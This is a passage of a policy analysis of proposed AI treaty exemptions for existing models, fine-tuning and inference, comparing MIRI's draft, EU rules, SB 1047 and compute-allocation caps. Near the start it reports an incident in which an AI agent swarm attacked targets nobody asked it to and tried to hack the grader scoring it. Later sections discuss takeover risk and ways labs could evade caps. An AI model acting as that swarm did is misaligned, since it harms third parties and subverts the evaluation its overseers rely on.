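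That point may already be close. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he's right, the frontier models of late 2026 may not belong in the same exemption as those of August 2025.

The Hugging Face incident is evidence of how such models behave. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader evaluating its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents.

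So the damage stayed small even though the agents behaved very badly. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

This is mainly an argument for limiting new models. A supporter of the exemption could fairly say that current models did little harm, and that developers now know what to guard against. But it is also an argument against a late cut-off date. If governments began negotiating now and took the year or two that MIRI expects, the treaty would start at the end of 2027 or later, after the period that worries Amodei. It would then permanently exempt the kind of model he fears.

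The exemption would be safer if an authority could test old models and suspend their use. The MIRI draft lets its agency require tests of models that come from declared training runs, which doesn't clearly include an old model that nobody has retrained. This gap is odd because the exempt models include the most capable ones in the world, and MIRI itself points out that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. A treaty could follow the EU's approach and let people keep their old models but apply safety duties to those models after a grace period. Suspension would work for closed models but would mostly come too late for open-weight ones.

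### A country without a frontier model

A country with good engineers and some large data centres might have no frontier model, while its rival runs one as large as Grok 4. If the country signed the MIRI draft, its rival could keep that model, but the country's own models would have to use 500 times less compute unless it got a special exception.

The country may be giving up a real opportunity. MIRI estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

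MIRI points to arms control to show that states will accept limits below what they already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Unlike those treaties, the AI draft lets the leading powers keep their best models. The naval treaty is also a warning, because Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States and left the treaty system in 1936.

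The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer match. Five states kept nuclear weapons, while the others renounced them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left and built a bomb. MIRI considers even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence.

It would be hard to make the AI bargain fairer by scrapping the leaders' models, because foreign observers couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy. They don't have this problem with a battleship, which they can watch a shipyard break up. The country without a frontier model would therefore need something else, most obviously guaranteed access to the existing models.

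The draft offers only part of that. It lets members own and make AI chips under supervision, and tells them to refuse chip sales to non-members by default. Anyone can also run open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, which is above the ban line. But a member has no right to use another country's closed models unless the owner agrees, so the country would depend on other states for the best AI. It would also have no vote on the rules, because the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto.

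A fairer version would give every member the right to buy access to the exempt models at ordinary prices for as long as the ban lasts. The agency could keep copies in monitored data centres in several countries, so that an owner couldn't cut off service during a dispute. But more copies would mean more chances for theft. Access to a commercial model also wouldn't reassure a government whose rival was using a better one for military planning. That government would probably also want security guarantees and a seat on the council.

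A country that is falling behind gains something even from an unequal freeze, because the freeze stops the gap from growing. A country that expects to catch up has much more reason to refuse, and its refusal would also do the most damage to the treaty.

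## Exempting fine-tuning and other later training

A fine-tuning exemption lets people train an existing model further without meeting the rules for training a new one. Businesses want to adapt existing models as well as use them. A hospital might teach a model its record format, or a software company might train one on its private code. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face listed more than a million models by the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Few of the people behind those models could afford the testing and incident reporting that the EU expects of frontier developers.

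Fine-tuning has also usually taken little compute, typically under 1% of what pre-training takes and sometimes under 0.01%, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. It mostly improved abilities the model already had.

But further training has no natural limit. A developer could take a model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, spend another 9 × 10^25 training it on general data, and call that fine-tuning. Neither run would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though together they use almost twice that. The US executive order of 2023 left unclear whether the second run would count. An exemption therefore needs its own limit, and lawmakers and treaty drafters have tried three kinds.

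### A fraction, a fixed amount or a low cap

The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction because training on the same new data takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed figure would penalise ordinary changes to large models. A company that can't find out the original compute uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other.

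A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the safety duties apply too. The Commission treats the threshold as an indication rather than a fixed rule, and it expected few companies to reach it in 2025. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training all counts towards the same model.

California's legislature set fixed thresholds in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning one of these models with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, had the same compute threshold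 but no cost threshold.

At Heim and Koessler's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, so the cost test would have made no difference at first. If computing kept getting cheaper at the recent rate, the price would have dropped below $10 million in about two years, and the rule would no longer have covered fine-tuning on that scale. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the $10 million threshold except for inflation adjustments.

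The bill had a bigger gap, as Pistillo and Villalobos read it, because fine-tuning wouldn't have counted at all if the starting model had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That would now leave out many leading models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the figure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

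The MIRI draft agreement caps each post-training run at 10^23 FLOP, and this includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. That much compute costs about $100,000 at MIRI's prices and is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 240 billion tokens, far more text than most companies own. The hospital could therefore adapt its model much as it does now, although it would need approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP. A serious attempt to make the model more capable would be illegal because it would exceed the cap, as DeepSeek's post-training of R1 did by a factor of seven or eight.

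Take a firm that spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a model first trained with 10^25.

| Rule | Result for this firm | Most it could add to this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Exempt, because it added only 20% | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SB 1047 | Exempt, because the starting model is too small | No limit in the fine-tuning rule |
| MIRI draft | Banned, at 20 times the cap | 10^23 FLOP per run |

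Under the EU rules, nobody owes safety duties for the modified model, because the original model is exactly at the 10^25 threshold, not above it, and the firm isn't a provider. This is odd, since the same work by the original developer would have triggered those duties by bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^25. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's draft guidelines of April 2025 could have made the modifier responsible once it had reason to know that the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25. The final version doesn't include that test.

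An exemption set as a fraction of a model's original training compute also becomes very large for the largest models. A third of Grok 4's training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the total used to train almost any model known in 2025. An exemption that large may be tolerable in a rule about who writes the documentation, but it would be much too loose for a treaty meant to stop more capable models from being built.

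### Later training is no longer small

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning has since lowered that share. The model attempts a large number of problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating all those attempts takes a lot of compute.

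Nobody outside the leading American companies knows exactly how much of their training compute goes on this. In 2025, Erben and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was the only developer of such models to have published details. The best recent figures come from Cursor, which makes AI coding software and builds its models on other firms' work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training that model took more compute than pre-training its base model. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The base's share fell to 15% for Composer 2.5, according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, which cites a chart from the company.

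These figures cover more than reinforcement learning, because Cursor also continues pre-training its base models on code. Cursor's share is probably higher than that of a lab that trains everything itself, because Cursor specialises in one kind of task and starts from a model that somebody else trained.

Research on the best way to split compute between training stages also points to a lower share for reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a scaling law to both stages and found that the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million, though these are tiny models. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the ideal share first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pre-training keeps the largest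 share when all the stages share one compute budget. Reinforcement learning may therefore never overtake pre-training, but even 20% is far more than the 1% that made fine-tuning look harmless.

The share of compute used for later training matters less than how much capability that training adds. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff, argues that reasoning training (post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length) adds more capability per FLOP than further pre-training does. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o this kind of training. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and 50% on difficult mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks the same amount of further pre-training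 would have made very little difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

Part of o1's gain came from letting the model think longer when it answers, which isn't training. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and science, where a computer can easily grade the answers. Even so, a firm that trained GPT-4o further, as OpenAI probably did to make o1, would comfortably pass the EU's test because it would have added less than a tenth of the original compute. R1-Zero would also pass.

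SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same GPT-4o base, and that post-training drove 18 months of improvement. If that's right, a treaty that banned new pre-training but exempted later training would have stopped none of that improvement.

There is, however, a serious argument that the early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute because the problems were short, and that the next ones will take far more. On long tasks, a model may produce a million tokens and get back a single mark for success or failure. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*,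 gives some support to the claim about growing resource needs, comparing the resources that full frontier post-training now demands to those for pre-training at the start of 2023.

If post-training takes a lot of compute, a narrow limit would be easier to enforce, because large runs are easier to find. This doesn't help if the limit exempts all post-training, or exempts post-training that uses up to a third of the original training compute.

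Another defence of the exemption is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem several times and counting the problems it solves at least once. If training only improved reliability, the average score would rise but this count would not. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows both rising throughout training. This is one company's result on coding problems, but it suggests that later training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

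Whether a limit covers later training also depends on what it measures. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss, so a company could stay within a limit on it and still make its model much more capable. Total training compute at least includes both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

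The boundary between training stages may not last. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) started from a shared pre-trained model and merged the later stages into one procedure. On puzzles, the merged procedure outperformed running those stages one after another, at both small and large budgets. A rule that depends on telling one technique from another will work less well over time. The MIRI draft avoids this problem for old models because it goes by the date the model was created.

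### Many small updates

A company that adds 3% of the original compute to somebody else's model every month has added 36% after a year, though no single update comes near the one-third threshold. The EU guidelines don't settle whether updates count cumulatively, so Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to keep a running total.

The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because its cap applies to each run and its definition of a run doesn't make clear when one ends and the next begins. The agency would know about a series of runs at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, since anyone doing them would have to report each one in advance, but it wouldn't see a series at 9 × 10^21 FLOP on a cluster too small for it to monitor.

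The obvious remedy is cumulative counting, which adds up all the training a model has had since its original version. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a form of this that would count fine-tuning towards the main threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

They get 15% from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to C^−0.15. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a drop of 2%, which is unlikely to be an accident. To get that, a developer must multiply its compute by

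0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4%. This is a neat way to find the smallest amount of extra pre-training that makes a detectable difference. It is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, since o1 probably made its jump with less than 10%. Cumulative counting prevents people from splitting a big run into small ones, but every FLOP still counts the same. A treaty would need a lower cap to allow for the more effective ones.

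### One model, several firms

The EU's fraction works even less well when a model passes from firm to firm. If each firm compares its own training compute with the compute used to train the model it received, each can add almost a third without becoming a provider. Eight firms in a row could multiply the original compute by almost (4/3)^8, or about ten.

Short chains already exist, though a chain of eight is far-fetched. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model starts from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor did the reinforcement learning for the previous version on a platform run by a third company, Fireworks, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

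BestHub attributes 7.5% of the compute behind Cursor's Composer 2.5 to K2, another 7.5% to K2.5, and the rest to Cursor's own training. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* reports 15.5 trillion training tokens and 32 billion active parameters per token, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If BestHub's percentages refer to FLOP, the total for Composer 2.5 is about 4 × 10^25, of which Cursor added 3.4 × 10^25.

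The EU rule handles this case well. Cursor added several times the compute of the base, so it would count as a provider. Under the guidelines, a provider that starts from existing parameters includes the compute used to train them, which brings the total well above 10^25. SB 1047 would not have covered this case because the starting model was far below 10^26, even though Cursor's share exceeds the bill's 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning. Under the MIRI draft, Cursor would have used about 340 times the cap, so one of the better-known products built on an open model couldn't exist in its present form.

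### The records that firms would have to keep

Cumulative counting only works if each firm knows how much training earlier firms did on the model. The count has to add up the extra training behind each set of parameters, rather than all the training a company does. If a firm makes forty versions of a model for forty customers, each by adding 1% extra training to the original, every version counts as 1%. If it instead trains each version from the previous one, the fortieth counts as 40%.

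For each update, a firm would have to record which model it started from, how much compute it used and which model came out, and pass the running total of compute to whoever trains the model next. A firm that fine-tunes on text can easily calculate its compute by multiplying tokens by parameters, but the calculation is harder with reinforcement learning. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides the compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running the grader, and recommends that researchers report the split as well as the total. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train a separate grading model. Whether a treaty should count the compute used to generate attempts is part of a larger question about inference.

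Estimating compute from chip records can also mislead. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. An inspector who assumed 50%, as the Commission did in its example, would overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning by a factor of 2.5 to 10, and might wrongly conclude that a compliant firm had broken the cap.

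A treaty could spare most firms by ignoring updates below, say, 10^21 FLOP. That much computing costs about $1,000 and is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on more than two billion tokens. Someone trying to cheat would need a hundred consecutive updates of that size to reach MIRI's cap. The treaty could also make companies that rent out chips for training responsible for compliance, since they must already measure usage to bill customers. A small business that fine-tunes through such a service would then have almost nothing to do.

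Open-weight models are the weak point. A developer that licenses a closed model can write reporting duties and audit rights into the contract, as Orrick recommends. Orrick warns that similar terms on an open model could disqualify it from the EU's open-source exemptions, which require that people be free to modify the model. Firms also don't always volunteer which model they built on. Cursor did not confirm that Composer 2 was based on Kimi until users had spotted references to Kimi, eWeek reports.

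That leaves the hardware as the main check on anyone who downloads a model and trains it in private. The 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored would take two years to reach its limit on new models, but only 73 days to reach the post-training cap. To enforce that cap as strictly as the limit on new models, MIRI would have to monitor clusters as small as two chips.

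## Exempting inference

A limit on only a few frontier training runs would leave inference, the running of trained models, alone. Supporters of such a limit mainly have customers in mind, such as an office worker who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. But AI companies also run models for their own purposes, and some of that work helps to build the next model. The chips that train a model can also run it, so an inspector who finds a busy cluster has to work out what the chips are doing.

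### Three uses of the same computation

External inference serves customers through apps, coding tools and direct connections to other companies' software. Internal inference has two main uses. Researchers at the company use models to write code, plan experiments and analyse results. The company also uses models to produce training material, including synthetic text and the practice attempts that reinforcement learning depends on.

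A promise to "spare deployment" clearly covers only serving customers. It may or may not cover research, because companies call their own staff's use of a new model "internal deployment." Generating training data isn't deployment in any ordinary sense, though the chips run a finished model much as they would for a customer.

Using inference for AI research already seems important. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A treaty that exempted all inference would let a company run a hundred thousand copies of an existing model as researchers to look for ways to get more capability from the training runs that remained legal. The MIRI draft agreement would restrict the research itself to prevent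 this. A limit without such restrictions would have to address internal inference directly.

### Why a meter on a chip can't settle the question

Reinforcement learning changes the model only when the developer adjusts its parameters. Generating the practice attempts beforehand is inference, and so is grading them if the grader is a model.

A rough calculation gives the proportions. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model generates G tokens and the developer trains on U of them, then, leaving out the grader,

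generation's share of the FLOP = 2G / (2G + 6U).

If the developer trains on every token, generation takes 25% of the FLOP. But the developer may throw away attempts that teach the model little, such as those on problems it always solves. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the tokens, generation's share rises to 57%.

Generation takes up an even larger share of chip time than of computation, because a model writes one token after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the chips reach 5% of their peak speed while generating and 30% while updating the parameters, generation takes two thirds of the chip time when the developer trains on all the generated text, and 89% when it trains on a quarter of it. So a cluster doing reinforcement learning may spend most of its time on inference.

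Counting operations doesn't show whether a model is producing a mathematics solution for a student or for the next training run. More sophisticated monitoring might detect when the model is being updated, because the chips then have to calculate adjustments and share them. But a developer could generate the solutions in one data centre and update the model in another, and the first would appear to be serving customers.

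An output's use can also change after it is generated. A company might answer a customer's question today, keep the transcript and train on it next year. An inspector would therefore need records that track where the output goes, not just a reading from the chip.

### The gap in current law

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. All three tie their duties to training compute and attach none to inference.

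This overstates the gap slightly, because inference that produces private synthetic data counts towards the EU's training total, and the EU's safety duties continue after a model goes into use. But a company takes on no new duties by running an old model a thousand times more, even if every copy is doing AI research. The AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to models that a company uses only internally, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties would apply to internal inference.

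Ansari also assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists and assumes a company that cooperates, so it offers a domestic regulator limited reassurance. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the most important case for an international agreement.

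### Limiting how fast models may run

One response is to give up the exemption. In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes controlling both training and inference, because the most capable systems need huge amounts of computing for both. Aguirre would put the controls in the chips. A regulator could license a set amount of training or inference, measured in time, FLOP or tokens, after which the user would need new permission. Chips could also limit the speed of a running model and refuse to connect to chips that weren't on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster.

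A speed limit applies to a model whether it is answering a customer, designing an experiment or practising mathematics, so nobody has to classify the work by its purpose. The regulator can also turn a model off by refusing to renew the licence.

Aguirre's plan is easier to enforce than a limit that depends on purpose, but it would no longer leave deployment alone, and it would burden customers and states far more. If the permitted speed were high, only unusually large systems would reach it, not ordinary chatbots. If it were low enough to slow automated research seriously, it would slow paying customers too. A speed limit on each model also wouldn't stop a company from running more copies, which is why the limit on connections matters. And every government would have to trust whoever held the power to withhold licences.

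### Guaranteeing a share for customers

Several designs from 2026 keep the distinction between serving customers and the lab's own work, and regulate how a company divides its computing. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a plan for American law that could later become international. AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published it in August, shortly after AI company employees published their statement on pacing. The plan would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including research to make models more capable.

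This would have been a drastic change for OpenAI, which Epoch AI estimates split its computing about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. If all the inference was for customers, OpenAI would have had to cut R&D from 50% of its computing to 30% and devote most of that 30% to safety.

The safety requirement relies on publication because outsiders would struggle to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the reserved computing to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods if they had to reveal them, so the AI Futures Project would start with about 5% and raise the figure if the arrangement worked.

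The customer requirement has a loophole. A lab could pay another firm to generate practice attempts on the lab's own model, then buy back the results for training. Because the firm is a customer, the computation would count as external inference. The project would close this loophole by forbidding companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customer data. The project suggests that whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the shares if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

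If the customer share were 100%, the rule would amount to a pause. The company could sell as much inference as it liked, but would have to leave any unsold computing power idle. It might still generate a large stock of training data before the rule began, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

Below 100%, a share limits how fast a company can do research, but it doesn't limit the size of a training run. For a company with a million H100s, which is within the range of the largest developers at the end of 2025, 5% would be 50,000 chips. At half their peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in the MIRI draft, in about 11 hours, and a run of 10^26 FLOP in 47 days. The company would have no chips left for experiments in the meantime. But if the danger comes from one very large run, a share only delays that run. Preventing it would also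 require a training threshold.

One can also question whether customers should be the protected group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take extra computing for safety research from either customers or capabilities research. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the computing from customers, and taking more of it early on, reduces that chance to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

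That result is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict the lab but not its customers, though it probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, the regulator has to meet a deadline for each new capability, so it can't choose the long delay that supporters of a training limit want. And 51% is not a good outcome. Gan's model supports doing much more safety research early more strongly than it supports leaving capabilities research alone.

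### A cap on capabilities research

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project proposed a more direct rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The rule would cap the share of computing that a company uses to make AI more capable, and let it use the rest for customers, safety work and misuse monitoring.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
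|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row is small but important. Larsen and Dean count customer conversations as capabilities work if the company later trains on them, so the company starts at 66% and ends at 20%. They classify work by where its output goes, as the reinforcement learning problem requires. Practice attempts and the work of internal coding agents also count when they help improve a model.

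To produce such a table, the company would log every job on its chips. An entry for inference would include the chip time, the model, the person or account that requested it, and whether the output feeds into training. In the longer web version, Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check them.

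The hard part is deciding which work counts as capabilities research. A tool that catches an AI agent's mistakes might make the agent both safer and better at long tasks. Larsen and Dean would count work that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. They point out that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but would leave no room for safety work or customers. They would ignore activities that use very little computing, which seems sensible because a small job can't take up much of the cap. This exemption would let through important ideas that need little computing, though a cap on computing can't do much about those.

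The web version estimates that thorough auditing could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about companies misclassifying work or doing it on somebody else's chips, because neither requires an outright lie.

#### How much time a cap would buy

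Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems doing AI research make progress accelerate rapidly. They call the estimate rough. It depends on the cap starting in January, about six weeks after they published the estimate, and on companies being unable to do much capabilities research under another label.

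The AI Futures Project made a similar assumption explicit when it modelled its earlier 70% and 25% shares. It assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, doubling the effective computing left for capabilities research. The modelled rule began only once AI could fully automate software engineering. These modelling choices are reasonable but untested, because nobody has run a leading AI company under such a rule.

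A fixed percentage cap also allows more research as companies buy more chips. A company that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its computing will be doing as much of it as before once it has 4.4 times as much computing, which would take just over two years if its stock of chips doubled every year. The research would still go more slowly than without the cap, but a treaty meant to hold the amount of research steady would have to keep lowering the percentage.

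The AI Futures Project has a related criticism of fixed shares, including its own. Most of the delay comes early, while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover either. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement.

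IFP, an American policy institute, has proposed a conditional version. Its plan would first identify kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. It would then push a company to move resources out of that research, for instance into inference and new applications, only if the company crossed a threshold. This would burden companies less if the danger turned out to be remote, but somebody would have to notice in time that a company had crossed the threshold.

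#### Whether rivals could accept it

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that capping research would harm the United States less than people fear. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China devoted half its computing power to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units to 0.5, where China's total is 1). The United States could therefore slow its research considerably and still run far more AI than China in its economy and armed forces.

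This is a good argument that Washington might accept a cap, but the same figures give Beijing a reason to object. If both countries capped research at 15% of their computing, American companies would still have nine times as much research computing as Chinese ones. China might ask for an absolute limit instead, which would require the United States to give up most of that advantage. The advantage could also matter less if either side cheated. The states would have to inspect one another's computing jobs as well as their chips.

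### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive added details to his September call for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, third-party evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier", which would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

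The speed limit applies to internal inference. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. The company could sell the new model to customers in the meantime, so the public might get it before the company's own capabilities researchers, reversing the usual order. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a stronger version with a lag of perhaps nine months. It considered the reversal an advantage because society would have more time to respond.

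Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. If Anthropic loses control of its models after six more generations, and progress stops completely during each wait, the policy delays that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without assurances that competitors will do the same, arguing that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay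 doing so.

Progress would continue during the wait because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström's deliberately generous calculation gives more than twice that delay.

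Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was less dismissive. Lifland called the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the technique, but wanted a longer wait. His results and Gould and Bostock's can be set beside the estimate for a cap:

| Rule | Modelled delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | About a year | Intelligence explosion |
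| 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work |
| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 14 days (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14 days (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| One six-week pre-training delay (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

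The estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he assumed the longer wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to a significantly more capable model, so a company would have a reason to release many modest updates and claim that none qualified.

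In his essay, Amodei partly answers the criticism. He presents the 14 days as a first step that Anthropic may lengthen, and thinks even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He also defends the six-week pre-training delay as "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

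A company can lose a good deal commercially by waiting six weeks to start a training run, even if the wait delays dangerous AI by only two or three days. When Anthropic postponed a run, its research continued, so the eventual run could use whatever the researchers had discovered in the meantime. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this accumulated progress a "software overhang". It matters for any training limit, because capabilities could jump suddenly once authorities approve a run, and a rival might steal the improvements before then. A permanent ban would do more than a six-week delay, because the large run would never happen, but the overhang would still make every run below the threshold more capable.

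In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap alone to be about as good as a waiting period alone, or slightly better, and the combination to be best if politics allowed it. The cap slows research immediately, while the waiting period has more effect later, when each new model is a much better researcher than the last. They would support whichever was clearly easier to achieve. A waiting period would require an auditor to account for all of a company's chips, in case the forbidden model was running on undeclared ones, even though it sounds easier than a cap because it needs no percentages.

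### When the customer builds AI

Suppose a company that trains its own models buys access to Claude and uses it to write training code and design experiments. This is external inference because Anthropic is serving a customer, but the buyer is using it for AI research that may help build a competing model. A rule that exempts inference for all customers, regardless of who they are, would not restrict this use.

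Two leading labs could exploit this together. Say each has the same amount of computing and a 15% cap on capabilities research. Each sells 40% of its computing to the other, which uses it to run AI researchers. Both report 15% for capabilities research and a large share for customers, but each is using the equivalent of 55% of its own computing to develop better models. The ban on buying AI-generated data might apply if they trained directly on the output, but it probably wouldn't cover code, advice or the design of an experiment.

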